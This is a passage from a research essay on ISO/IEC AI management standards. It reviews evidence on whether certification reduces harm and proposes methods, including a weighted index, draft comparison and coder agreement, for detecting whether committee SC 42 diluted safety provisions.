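Only the differences for fatal accidents and within construction are statistically significant. Firm size may explain part of the construction difference, because the certified builders were larger and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. Across the economy, selection seems to make certified firms look worse, because certificates are more common in sectors with many accidents. After allowing for size and broad sector, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues still found slightly fewer minor accidents in certified firms, but certification explained almost none of the variation.

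The figure for fatal accidents is alarming, but a small number of deaths in small firms could produce it. It is an average of each firm's own rate, so one death in a firm of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000. About 11 such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would be enough to give the average of 0.59 per 1,000.

The survey also implies that 37 per cent of the firms had a certificate, which seems far too high for a sample with more than 1,400 firms of fewer than ten employees. The survey team checked managers' answers against outside data where it could, but some managers may have confused having a certificate with having a safety system. That would make any real effect harder to see.

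This result and the American one could both be true if dangerous sectors seek certificates more often but, within each sector, the safer workplaces are the ones that seek them. The American study is better evidence of an effect because it follows workplaces over time, whereas the Spanish survey compares different firms at one moment.

### Quality and pollution

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite David Levine and Michael Toffel's 2010 study of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, as one of the few that warn readers about such complications. Levine and Toffel analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted the standard, but their total injury costs did not. Since ISO 9001 concerns product quality, even a slight fall suggests that orderly procedures can have some benefit beyond their purpose.

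Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They found that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced the time a facility spent in breach of the law, even after they accounted for each facility's past record and the possibility that compliant facilities were more likely to seek certification. In a companion article on more than 3,000 facilities, they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others.

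Management systems may improve legal compliance for two reasons. Some facilities break the law because they do not know what it requires, and a management system requires them to find out. Others break it deliberately, and an outside audit makes this harder. Setting up the system and having the first audit could cost more than $100,000 per facility, which firms accept partly because the certificate improves their reputation.

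Both mechanisms rely on something outside the standard. The Clean Air Act gave these facilities legal duties and limits, and ISO 14001 helped them comply. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must also commit to meeting legal requirements, but it has much less to comply with where the law sets no limit for its AI. Management standards may therefore work best alongside limits. If so, the success of ISO 14001 is a poor argument for using a management standard alone.

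### Certificates without real adoption

A firm can also obtain a certificate without changing much. Consultants write the procedures, employees prepare the records shortly before the audit, and everyone then goes back to working as before. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues think this may explain their weak results. They cite research, some of it Boiral's, for the view that firms adopt ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 mainly to gain legitimacy. A firm in a dangerous industry is under more pressure to look responsible, so it has more reason to want a certificate whether or not it intends to improve.

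In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared how thoroughly facilities certified to ISO 14001 had put the standard into practice. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found no significant difference in environmental performance between facilities that had invested little time or money in their systems and firms without the standard.

An average effect can therefore hide two very different groups. To take a hypothetical split, if half of the certified workplaces in the American injury study had adopted OHSAS 18001 properly and the other half only on paper, the average reduction of 20 per cent could mean 40 per cent in the first half and none in the second. Both halves would hold the same certificate, so a customer could not tell them apart.

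Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these strategies can help, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for them to be society's main means of protecting the environment. The evidence on workplace safety seems to support the same conclusion.

### How certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works

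A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. This body should be accredited, meaning a national accreditation organisation, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, has checked its competence.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifying management systems. Auditors first examine the company's documents and readiness, then check whether it follows its system. They return at least once a year, and the company has to renew the certificate every three years. Under these rules, the client's payment counts as a threat to the auditor's impartiality, and a certification body may not also sell advice on management systems.

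ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for audits against 42001, including what auditors need to know about AI. This addresses one of the problems in the meat plants, where inspectors could not judge the design of a plan. An auditor who understands machine learning is more likely to notice that a company has tested its X-ray tool only on images from one hospital. But the auditor still applies 42001, and so cannot fail the company for choosing a low threshold.

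The certificate covers the company's management system, not a model or a product, and under the general rules the company may not put the certification mark on a product. The certificate applies within a stated scope, which the company proposes, so someone comparing two AI companies' certificates should read the scope first.

Several large developers hold certificates:

- Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification of its AI management system.
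- Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe.
- Microsoft announced one in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

The Amazon and Microsoft certificates cover particular services, so they are not evidence of how either company manages the rest of its AI. A certificate for a service also does not have to cover how another company trained the underlying model. This matters for dangers that arise in training, because the company selling the service may have no control over them.

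No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether certification to 42001 reduces harm. The standard dates from December 2023, so there has been little time to do so. Researchers repeating the workplace injury study for AI would need to count each company's harmful incidents before and after certification, and measure how much people used its systems. The United States has collected injury figures for decades, but reporting of AI incidents is patchy. Coglianese and Crum point to a voluntary public repository of AI incidents and propose a mandatory, centralised system. With voluntary reports, a certified company might appear to become more dangerous simply because it had started to record its failures.

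### Which hazards need a test of the model

The older studies mostly concern frequent, visible harms that managers can count and learn from, such as workplace injuries and pollution. They are relevant to similar failures in AI, but much less relevant to failures that are rare, hidden inside a model, or too severe for trial and error.

| Hazard | What a management system can do | Need for a test of the model |
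|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on users' reports of harm | Assign responsibility and check that someone responds | Little |
| Staff use a tool for a purpose it was not built for | Set rules, train staff and monitor use | Some, if the company wants to allow the new use |
| An update brings back a fault that engineers had fixed | Require checks before each release | Yes, a repeat of the earlier test |
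| An X-ray tool misses too many cases of pneumonia | Require validation and follow-up | Yes, on patients like those it will serve |
| A chatbot gives dangerous instructions under attack | Require red teaming and a process for fixing what it finds | Yes, with specified attacks |
| A model behaves well in tests and badly in use | Require monitoring after release | Yes, though an ordinary test may miss it |

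Coglianese and Crum point out that a model for reading chest X-rays might learn to rely on the timestamp in the corner of the image instead of the patient's lungs. The tool could still pass the manufacturer's own F1 threshold, because the test images have the same timestamps. A test on images from another hospital would probably expose the problem. A good management system makes it more likely that someone runs such a test, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify the test.

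The division between management and testing is less clear in practice than in the table. In 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her consistently, and the human driver who should have been watching the road was allegedly watching television on a phone. Rules on supervising drivers might have helped with the driver's inattention. As for the software, Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. Someone would still have had to decide how well the car had to perform in those tests before it could use public roads.

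## How to detect dilution in a drafting history

A researcher can compare earlier and later drafts to see whether a committee weakened a clause. No published study seems to have done this for an SC 42 standard. The nearest precedent is in climate science, where governments approve texts by consensus and researchers have measured how the texts change.

### How governments changed the IPCC's summaries

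The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Scientists draft a policymakers' summary of each report, governments send written comments, and the scientists revise the draft. Government delegates then meet the scientists and approve the summary by consensus, one sentence at a time. This procedure is stricter than ISO's, and the governments disagree about climate policy at least as much as SC 42's members do about AI.

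Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final texts of eight summaries, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent. To see how much text disappeared along the way, the study used a simple ratio:

F = words deleted / words added

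F was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the summaries. It was much higher for the 2007 summary on the impacts of climate change (0.47) and the 2014 summary on how to limit it (0.33). Both had unusually tense approval sessions. The tension may have caused the deletions. But the scientists may also have rewritten so much beforehand that delegates struggled to keep up, which would have made the sessions tense.

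The table shows what happened to some politically sensitive passages in the summaries of 2013 and 2014.

| Passage | Words before | Words after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
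| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate convention (synthesis summary) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

Most of these passages grew, but the losses were severe where delegates could not agree. The 2014 summary on limiting climate change also lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. The two boxes on the convention are the most instructive, because one session approved and lengthened its box while another deleted its own. The subject alone did not decide the outcome, and Mach and colleagues think the way the scientific chairs ran each session mattered a good deal.

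For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also classified all 886 revisions by purpose. The scientists made 598 of these before the session, while answering written comments, most often to improve clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. Revisions during the session were more often meant to add policy relevance, fuller sets of examples, or emphasis. Changing how heavily the text qualified a finding accounted for only 5 per cent of the purposes before the session and 6 per cent during it.

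Two-thirds of the revisions came before the formal approval. If SC 42 works similarly, a researcher who looks only at the texts put to a vote will miss most of the changes.

The study has some weaknesses as a model. Members of its team had helped to produce the 2014 summary and knew it well, which made the purposes easier to identify but may have made the team more charitable about them. One researcher did the classification, a second checked it, and they resolved disagreements by discussion, but the article does not give a figure for how often they disagreed. Word counts are also a poor measure of strength, because adding exceptions to a sentence makes it longer but weaker. *Governmental approval*, a later chapter on the same procedure, argues that governments may in some cases make the reports irrelevant to policy, which could happen without the text getting shorter.

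### Which records are public

A researcher would want every version of a text, from the proposal form to the published standard, along with the votes and the dispositions of comments. Few of these are public for SC 42.

| Record | Who normally sees it | Public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal form | The committee and its national bodies | National bodies post some proposals for comment |
| Working drafts | Experts in the working group | Hardly any |
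| Committee drafts (CD) | National bodies and their experts | Hardly any |
| Draft international standard (DIS) | Anyone, where a national body holds a public enquiry | National bodies' websites; distributors' previews |
| Final draft (FDIS) | National bodies | Distributors' copies and previews |
| Votes by country | National bodies | SC 22's archive, for that committee only |
| Dispositions of comments | National bodies and their experts | A few open archives |
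| Plenary resolutions and convenors' reports | The committee | Copies on the Bureau of Indian Standards' website |

The archive of SC 22, the committee for programming languages, shows how much the missing records could add. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *Ballot Information* (2023) records the DIS vote on a catalogue of programming vulnerabilities, in which 16 P-members voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. But Canada, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and ISO itself also submitted comment files. The *Ballot Information* for the final draft (2024) records another unanimous vote, which opened almost 15 months after the first closed. A final vote normally follows a successful DIS only if the committee makes technical changes, so the content probably changed although no country had opposed it. The comment files would therefore be much more informative than the votes for this text.

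Japanese sources are useful for the dates and stages of SC 42's standards. ITSCJ, the commission that handles JTC 1's work in Japan, has also begun to publish digests of plenary reports in its newsletter. According to one digest, a standard on avatars could skip the final vote because countries had sent only editorial comments on the draft. The first digests do not cover SC 42, but a similar remark about an SC 42 standard would rule out a late change to its substance.

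JTC 1 posts its subcommittees' business plans, such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2022). Comparing several years of these plans is an easy way to find projects that have disappeared.

To get the rest, a researcher would probably have to join the national committee that mirrors SC 42, which usually means accepting confidentiality. ISO might let the researcher publish scores and totals by country but no draft text.

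### Comparing the drafts

The researcher should first remove text that SC 42 did not write. For a management-system standard, this means replacing "AI" with "XXX", the placeholder in the Harmonized Structure template, and deleting every sentence that matches the template. The researcher should use the edition that applied at the time, because a new edition can change a draft without anyone on the committee asking for it. Definitions copied from other standards should also be deleted.

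The researcher then divides what remains into provisions, each containing one duty or recommendation, and matches them across drafts by meaning. Clause numbers are unreliable because committees split, merge and move clauses. If a project becomes a series, the search has to cover every part, or a provision that moved from Part 1 to Part 2 will look deleted.

Six changes may indicate dilution, though each can also have a harmless explanation.

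| Change | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "should" | The duty made no sense for some organisations |
| A requirement moves to an informative annex | It was only an example from the start |
| The project becomes a lower type of document | The subject was not ready for a full standard |
| The scope becomes narrower | Another standard covers the rest |
| A threshold or test disappears | The test gave unreliable results |
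| "As determined by the organization" replaces a fixed duty | No single figure suited every use |

The coders also have to record changes that strengthen a requirement, such as "should" becoming "shall" or a new test being added. Otherwise the method would show dilution in any edited standard.

### A weighted index

A simple index can combine these changes. Each provision gets a score:

strength = w × f × c × k

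- w is importance: 2 if the provision directly concerns harm to people, otherwise 1.
- f is force: 1 for a requirement, 0.5 for a recommendation and 0 for anything weaker.
- c is content: 3 for a pass level with a test, 2 for a specified test or another fixed duty, and 1 if the organisation decides the details.
- k is coverage: 1 if the provision applies to everything it covered in the earlier draft, and a fraction if it applies to less.

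Weakening the verb, or moving the provision to an informative annex or a lower document type, reduces f. Removing a threshold or giving the organisation more discretion reduces c, and narrowing the scope reduces k. A deleted provision scores zero.

The following clause on red teaming is invented, as are all its figures.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Score | Later draft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
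| Attacks | Shall test the system with 500 listed prompts | 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4 | Shall test it with prompts that the organisation selects | 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| Failures | Shall fail on no more than 1% of the prompts | 2 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 6 | Should keep failures to a level that the organisation determines | 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Updates | Shall repeat the test after each update | 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4 | The same, but only for half of the systems | 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
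| Records | Shall keep the results for five years | 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | Unchanged | 2 |
| Warnings | No provision | 0 | Shall warn customers of a successful attack within 30 days | 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 11 |

The net loss is (16 − 11) / 16, or 31 per cent. The researcher should also report the losses (9 points) and gains (4 points) separately, because a net figure near zero could mean either that nothing changed or that the committee replaced a limit on dangerous answers with several new duties to keep customers informed.

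The weights are a matter of judgement, so the researcher should check the result with different ones. If every provision has the same weight, the net loss in the example is 28 per cent, close to the original result. But if a pass level is worth 6 instead of 3, the loss rises to 50 per cent, so someone who thinks pass levels matter far more than everything else will find more dilution in the same two drafts. The researcher should choose the weights before reading the later draft.

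The index measures only how binding and testable a standard's text is, so a standard with a high score may still be unsafe. A limit that every product already meets scores as high as a demanding one, and a useless test scores as high as a good one.

### Agreement between coders

Two people should code the drafts independently, without knowing which version came first or which countries commented on it. Someone who expects committees to weaken standards could otherwise read an ambiguous change as dilution.

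Simple agreement between the coders overstates how reliable they are, because most provisions do not change and the coders will agree about those anyway. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders examine 200 pairs of provisions. Both find weakening in 30 pairs, and neither finds it in 150. In the remaining 20, each coder finds weakening in ten pairs where the other does not. They agree on 90 per cent of the pairs. But each finds weakening in 40 pairs, or 20 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. Researchers often want about 0.8 before they rely on a classification, so these coders should clarify their rules and try again on a different set of provisions.

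### Who asked for the change

A weaker clause does not by itself show that a rival state weakened it. To trace the change, the researcher can use the disposition of comments, where each entry normally lists the country, the clause, the type of comment, the proposed wording and the group's decision. The researcher looks for the comment proposing the change and records who sent it, the reason given and how closely the new text follows the proposal. Several countries may have proposed the same change. If no comment proposed it, the change probably came from the editor, the working group or ISO's own staff.

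A country's overall success rate is misleading because it depends on the country's mix of editorial and technical comments. Suppose committees accept 90 per cent of every country's editorial comments and 40 per cent of its technical ones. A country that sends 80 editorial and 20 technical comments will have 80 of the 100 accepted, while one that sends 20 editorial and 80 technical comments will have 50 accepted. A fair comparison would use only technical comments that ask for similar things.

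The most useful way to test the rivalry explanation is to compare requests to weaken a clause with requests to strengthen it, sorted by who wrote the clause. If the United States tries to soften Chinese proposals more often than equally strict German ones, that suggests it is blocking a rival. If it objects to both at the same rate, it probably opposes strict clauses in general. The same test applies to China's comments on American proposals.

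The researcher should also compare contested and uncontested topics. A topic might count as contested if at least three countries sent technical comments on it at the first CD stage. Contested provisions will often start out stricter, which leaves more room to weaken them, so each should be matched with an uncontested provision that had a similar initial score. The researcher should not assume that contested provisions will be weakened more, since most of the sensitive passages in the IPCC study grew.

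One SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 25029, has a public record of why its scope changed. It covers AI-enhanced nudging, which means using AI to steer people's choices. The working group rewrote the scope in October 2024, and Filip set out the old and new versions with a reason for each change. The new scope drops the processes for self-assessment and third-party audits, so a coder would have to record it as narrower. The stated reason is "CA neutrality", an ISO/IEC principle that a standard should not favour any particular way of assessing conformity, whether by the supplier, the customer or an independent body. The new scope kept the requirements for designing responsible nudging. The removal looks like the effect of a drafting rule, although a country that disliked audits could have invoked the rule for its own reasons.

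The same project offers a rare chance to see how a draft changes when rivals join. It began in JTC 21 and moved to joint development under ISO's lead in 2024. Filip describes the comments on the proposal ballot as "challenging" and reports that participants at the first international meetings agreed on major changes to the working draft. If the last purely European draft still exists, a researcher could compare it with the text after China and the United States joined. Many other countries joined at the same time, so the researcher would still need the dispositions to identify who wanted each change.

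### Content that nobody proposed

These methods cannot detect a limit that the experts left out because they expected it to be rejected. The first draft would already be mild, so the index would show no loss.

Failed proposals are the best available indirect evidence. A researcher can collect every preliminary project that lapsed, every proposal that lost its ballot and every proposal that its sponsor withdrew, then score them the same way as the drafts. If the failed proposals contained more tests and limits than successful ones on similar subjects, it becomes more plausible that expected or actual refusal kept such requirements out of the standards. If they were no stricter, that explanation loses much of its support.

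The proposal on reliability assessment would be a good place to start, because Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected at the Versailles plenary to holding a ballot on it. The ballot on the proposal, numbered TS 25570, opened anyway on 4 November (ISO/IEC, 2024). The proposed document would describe reliability metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing them. The three countries' comments would show whether they objected to the measurements, the quality of the draft or the extra work.

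Another candidate is a possible binding successor to TR 42106, a report on benchmarking different levels of AI quality. According to Filip, the working group had moved discussion of this idea into a preliminary project on trustworthiness labels. A graded label would need thresholds between grades, so this project is one of the few places where SC 42's experts might have proposed some. If the project ends without a proposal, it would be worth asking the participants why.

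Even a record of failed proposals omits ideas that an expert dropped before writing anything down. Interviews can recover some of these. *Changing climate change*, an article about the IPCC and the carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit for a given level of warming), relied partly on interviews with the scientists. They had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the focus on cumulative emissions, but they kept the subject in the report and prepared their text to withstand the objections. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed it in the approval session. The passage survived, and Mach and colleagues found that it was one of those that grew.

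People who expect resistance may therefore prepare a stronger case instead of giving up. This example is biased, though, since a researcher noticed the carbon budget because it survived. The interviewer should also ask SC 42's experts about clauses they considered and abandoned, preferably before telling them the study is about rivalry. Experts who work in both SC 42 and JTC 21 would be especially useful, since they could have proposed a limit in one committee and kept quiet about it in the other.

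### The public history of ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

The dates for ISO/IEC 42001 come from several countries' records.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | SC 42 approves the project plan |
| 23 March 2022 | The second committee draft goes out for comment |
| 14 November 2022 | BSI, the British national body, issues the DIS for public comment |
| 6 October 2023 | The vote on the final draft opens |
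| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

Sugimura, the chair of Japan's national committee for SC 42, lists the date of the second CD in a table in *AI国際標準化の不思議* (roughly, "the wonders of international AI standardisation"). A second CD usually means that the first did not produce consensus, so the two drafts and the comments between them are probably the most valuable part of the record, but they are not public.

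The draft international standard (DIS) was public. The AI Standards Hub, a British website on AI standards, directed readers to BSI's portal, where they could read it and comment until early January 2023. *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) is BSI's catalogue entry for the same draft, which BSI withdrew on the day the standard appeared. Some libraries may still have copies. For the final draft, iTeh offers a clean version and a redline, which marks changes from an earlier text. A researcher would need to check which earlier text that is, because the redline may show only changes made by ISO's editors.

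Anyone with the DIS and the published standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged, could apply the index, but only to the last 13 months of the 38-month project. The comparison would be a poor test of whether SC 42 deleted performance limits, since the template prohibits them, but it could show whether the committee softened its own provisions on impact assessment, risk treatment and the controls in Annex A.

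The scope contains one visible change. According to the AI Standards Hub, the 2022 draft was meant to help organisations "meet applicable regulatory requirements", while the ISO/IEC (2023) version has only "applicable requirements". A coder could read the removal of "regulatory" as weakening the link to the law or as broadening coverage to include requirements in contracts and industry codes. The second reading seems better. Either way, the sentence imposes no duty, so the change should not affect the index.

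Publication was also four months late. CMS's *Managing AI*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, still listed August 2023 as the expected date. The delay could have come from a hard argument over content, but also from editing or a shortage of time.

The title of ISO/IEC 23894 changed in a more suspicious way. Sugimura's table lists the DIS, whose vote had closed in April 2022, as "Risk management", but a list from the Cabinet Office of Japan gives the title of the standard published in February 2023 as "Guidance on risk management". The DIS probably contained no requirements, since the standard follows ISO 31000, which is itself only guidance. If it did contain them, the change was dilution on a large scale. Two other SC 42 titles changed from "guidelines" to "guidance" between the same two lists, so the committee or ISO's editors may just have been making titles consistent. A researcher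 could settle the question in an afternoon by searching a copy of the DIS for "shall", the word that marks requirements in ISO standards.

### Functional safety

The functional safety work has so far gone in the opposite direction from dilution, from an informative report towards requirements. SC 42 approved work on the report, TR 5469, in June 2020. On 11 September 2023, before the vote on the finished report opened on 6 October, the committee registered TS 22440 under the title "Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements". The report was therefore not a fallback that the experts accepted after failing to agree on requirements.

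The main risk came from the April 2024 decision to divide TS 22440 into Part 1 (requirements), Part 2 (guidance) and Part 3 (examples). According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the scope did not change, and all three parts cover the same uses of AI in safety functions. The division makes sense because engineers can more easily see what they have to do if the guidance is separate. But it also gives the group an easy way to weaken a disputed requirement, by moving it from Part 1 to Part 2 and changing "shall" to "should".

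A researcher should therefore compare the original single draft with all three parts together. If the group moved provisions to Part 2 mainly after particular countries objected, that would be good evidence of dilution. If the group moved only explanations and examples, the index would not change much.

SC 42 planned to publish the series in April 2026, but in June 2026 it had just finished collecting comments on the committee drafts. The comments on Part 1 should show whether any country asked for numerical targets or tried to remove them.

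### The 2024 scope changes

SC 42 changed several scopes at its two plenaries in 2024 and described each change as a clarification. The resolutions contain the amended wording, but if the original marks deletions with strikethrough, a plain-text copy loses the marks and the deleted words appear to be part of the new scope.

For ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, the scope in the April resolution offers "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems" and extends TS 8200, the specification on controllability. It contains no requirements. The Japanese government's list shows that SC 42 had already registered the project as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems" in August 2023, so the 2024 change does not explain their absence, and any weakening would have to be earlier. The subject first appeared in August 2022 as a preliminary project called "Oversight of AI systems", so the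 place to look for abandoned requirements is that project's papers and the proposal form that followed.

ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, records what an AI system does so that people can investigate it later. Its scope changed in more interesting ways.

| Date | What the scope covers |
|---|---|
| March 2024, registration | Common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model, for use with a risk management system |
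| October 2024, plenary resolution | Common capabilities, requirements, and guidance on a supporting information model |
| November 2025, DIS | Common capabilities and requirements |

The first version comes from ISO/IEC (2024) and the second from the resolution that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed without objection in Versailles. The resolution may combine old and new text, which would explain its awkward wording. If so, the committee had already reached the shorter version in October.

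The scope thus lost the information model and the link to risk management, but both remain in the standard. The DIS, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) reproduces, gives the information model as an example in an informative annex. This weakened the standard if the model was a requirement in the working draft, but if it was always an example, the committee only tidied the scope. The link to risk management became stronger, if anything, because Clause 6 now requires that risk "shall be considered" in deciding which events to detect and log. A researcher who relied on scope statements would have counted that link as deleted.

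Other provisions in the body of the draft are also worth tracing back through earlier versions. The draft only recommends a timestamp for log entries. The system must make connections between events traceable, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log, which limits the organisation's discretion a little. Under the index, most of these provisions would have full force but a low score for content. The working drafts would show whether they ever scored higher.

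National bodies voted on the DIS between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It had become a final draft by June 2026, its editor reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC kept the shorter scope.

The European committee is writing its own logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), without Chinese or American votes. The draft has a separate clause on identifying events, so a clause-by-clause comparison with ISO/IEC 24970 would be fairly easy. The European text supports the AI Act, which requires logging, so it may be stricter for that reason alone. It would be more telling if the two were about equally strict despite the law. An early European proposal that BSI posted for comment also mentioned support for a second document, on assessing conformity. Neither logging draft has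 to contain material on conformity, but a search for lost content should include it.

Narrowing a standard's scope can also be unrelated to safety. In Versailles, SC 42 narrowed its specification on lightweight systems to exclude methods for making AI training more efficient, and Canada and Germany abstained. Coders should record the change but give it less weight than the removal of a safety test.

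### Results that would count against dilution

A researcher should write down in advance which results would count against dilution, because almost any drafting history contains a few softened clauses. The following would be evidence that a project had not lost safety content:

- its early drafts contained no more tests, limits or fixed duties than the published text;
- gains were about as large as losses, and did not consist mainly of paperwork;
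- provisions that seemed to disappear had moved to another binding part or another standard.

Some drafts will probably show a real loss of safety content. Rivalry would be a less likely cause if the losses were just as large in JTC 21, if close allies and ISO's editors had asked for most of them, or if committees accepted requests from the United States and China to weaken clauses no more often than similar requests from other countries. Immature measurement would be a better explanation if members objected to a particular test and then accepted a stricter clause once someone had improved the test.

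If the early drafts were as mild as the final ones, the researcher would still have to examine the failed proposals and interview experts before ruling out anticipation, in which drafters leave out limits because they fear rivals will object. But if the proposals contained no limits either, and experts from several countries said in confidence that they had never wanted any, it would be unreasonable to keep attributing the missing limits to anticipation.

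SC 42 had published only 29 documents by June 2026, excluding Technical Reports. A single standard may contain hundreds of provisions, but they are not independent cases, because the same editor and the same few experts influenced all of them. A first study could therefore examine perhaps six projects closely, including the nudging standard, TS 22440 and 42001. It would be more likely to show how particular clauses changed than to produce a reliable average for the committee.
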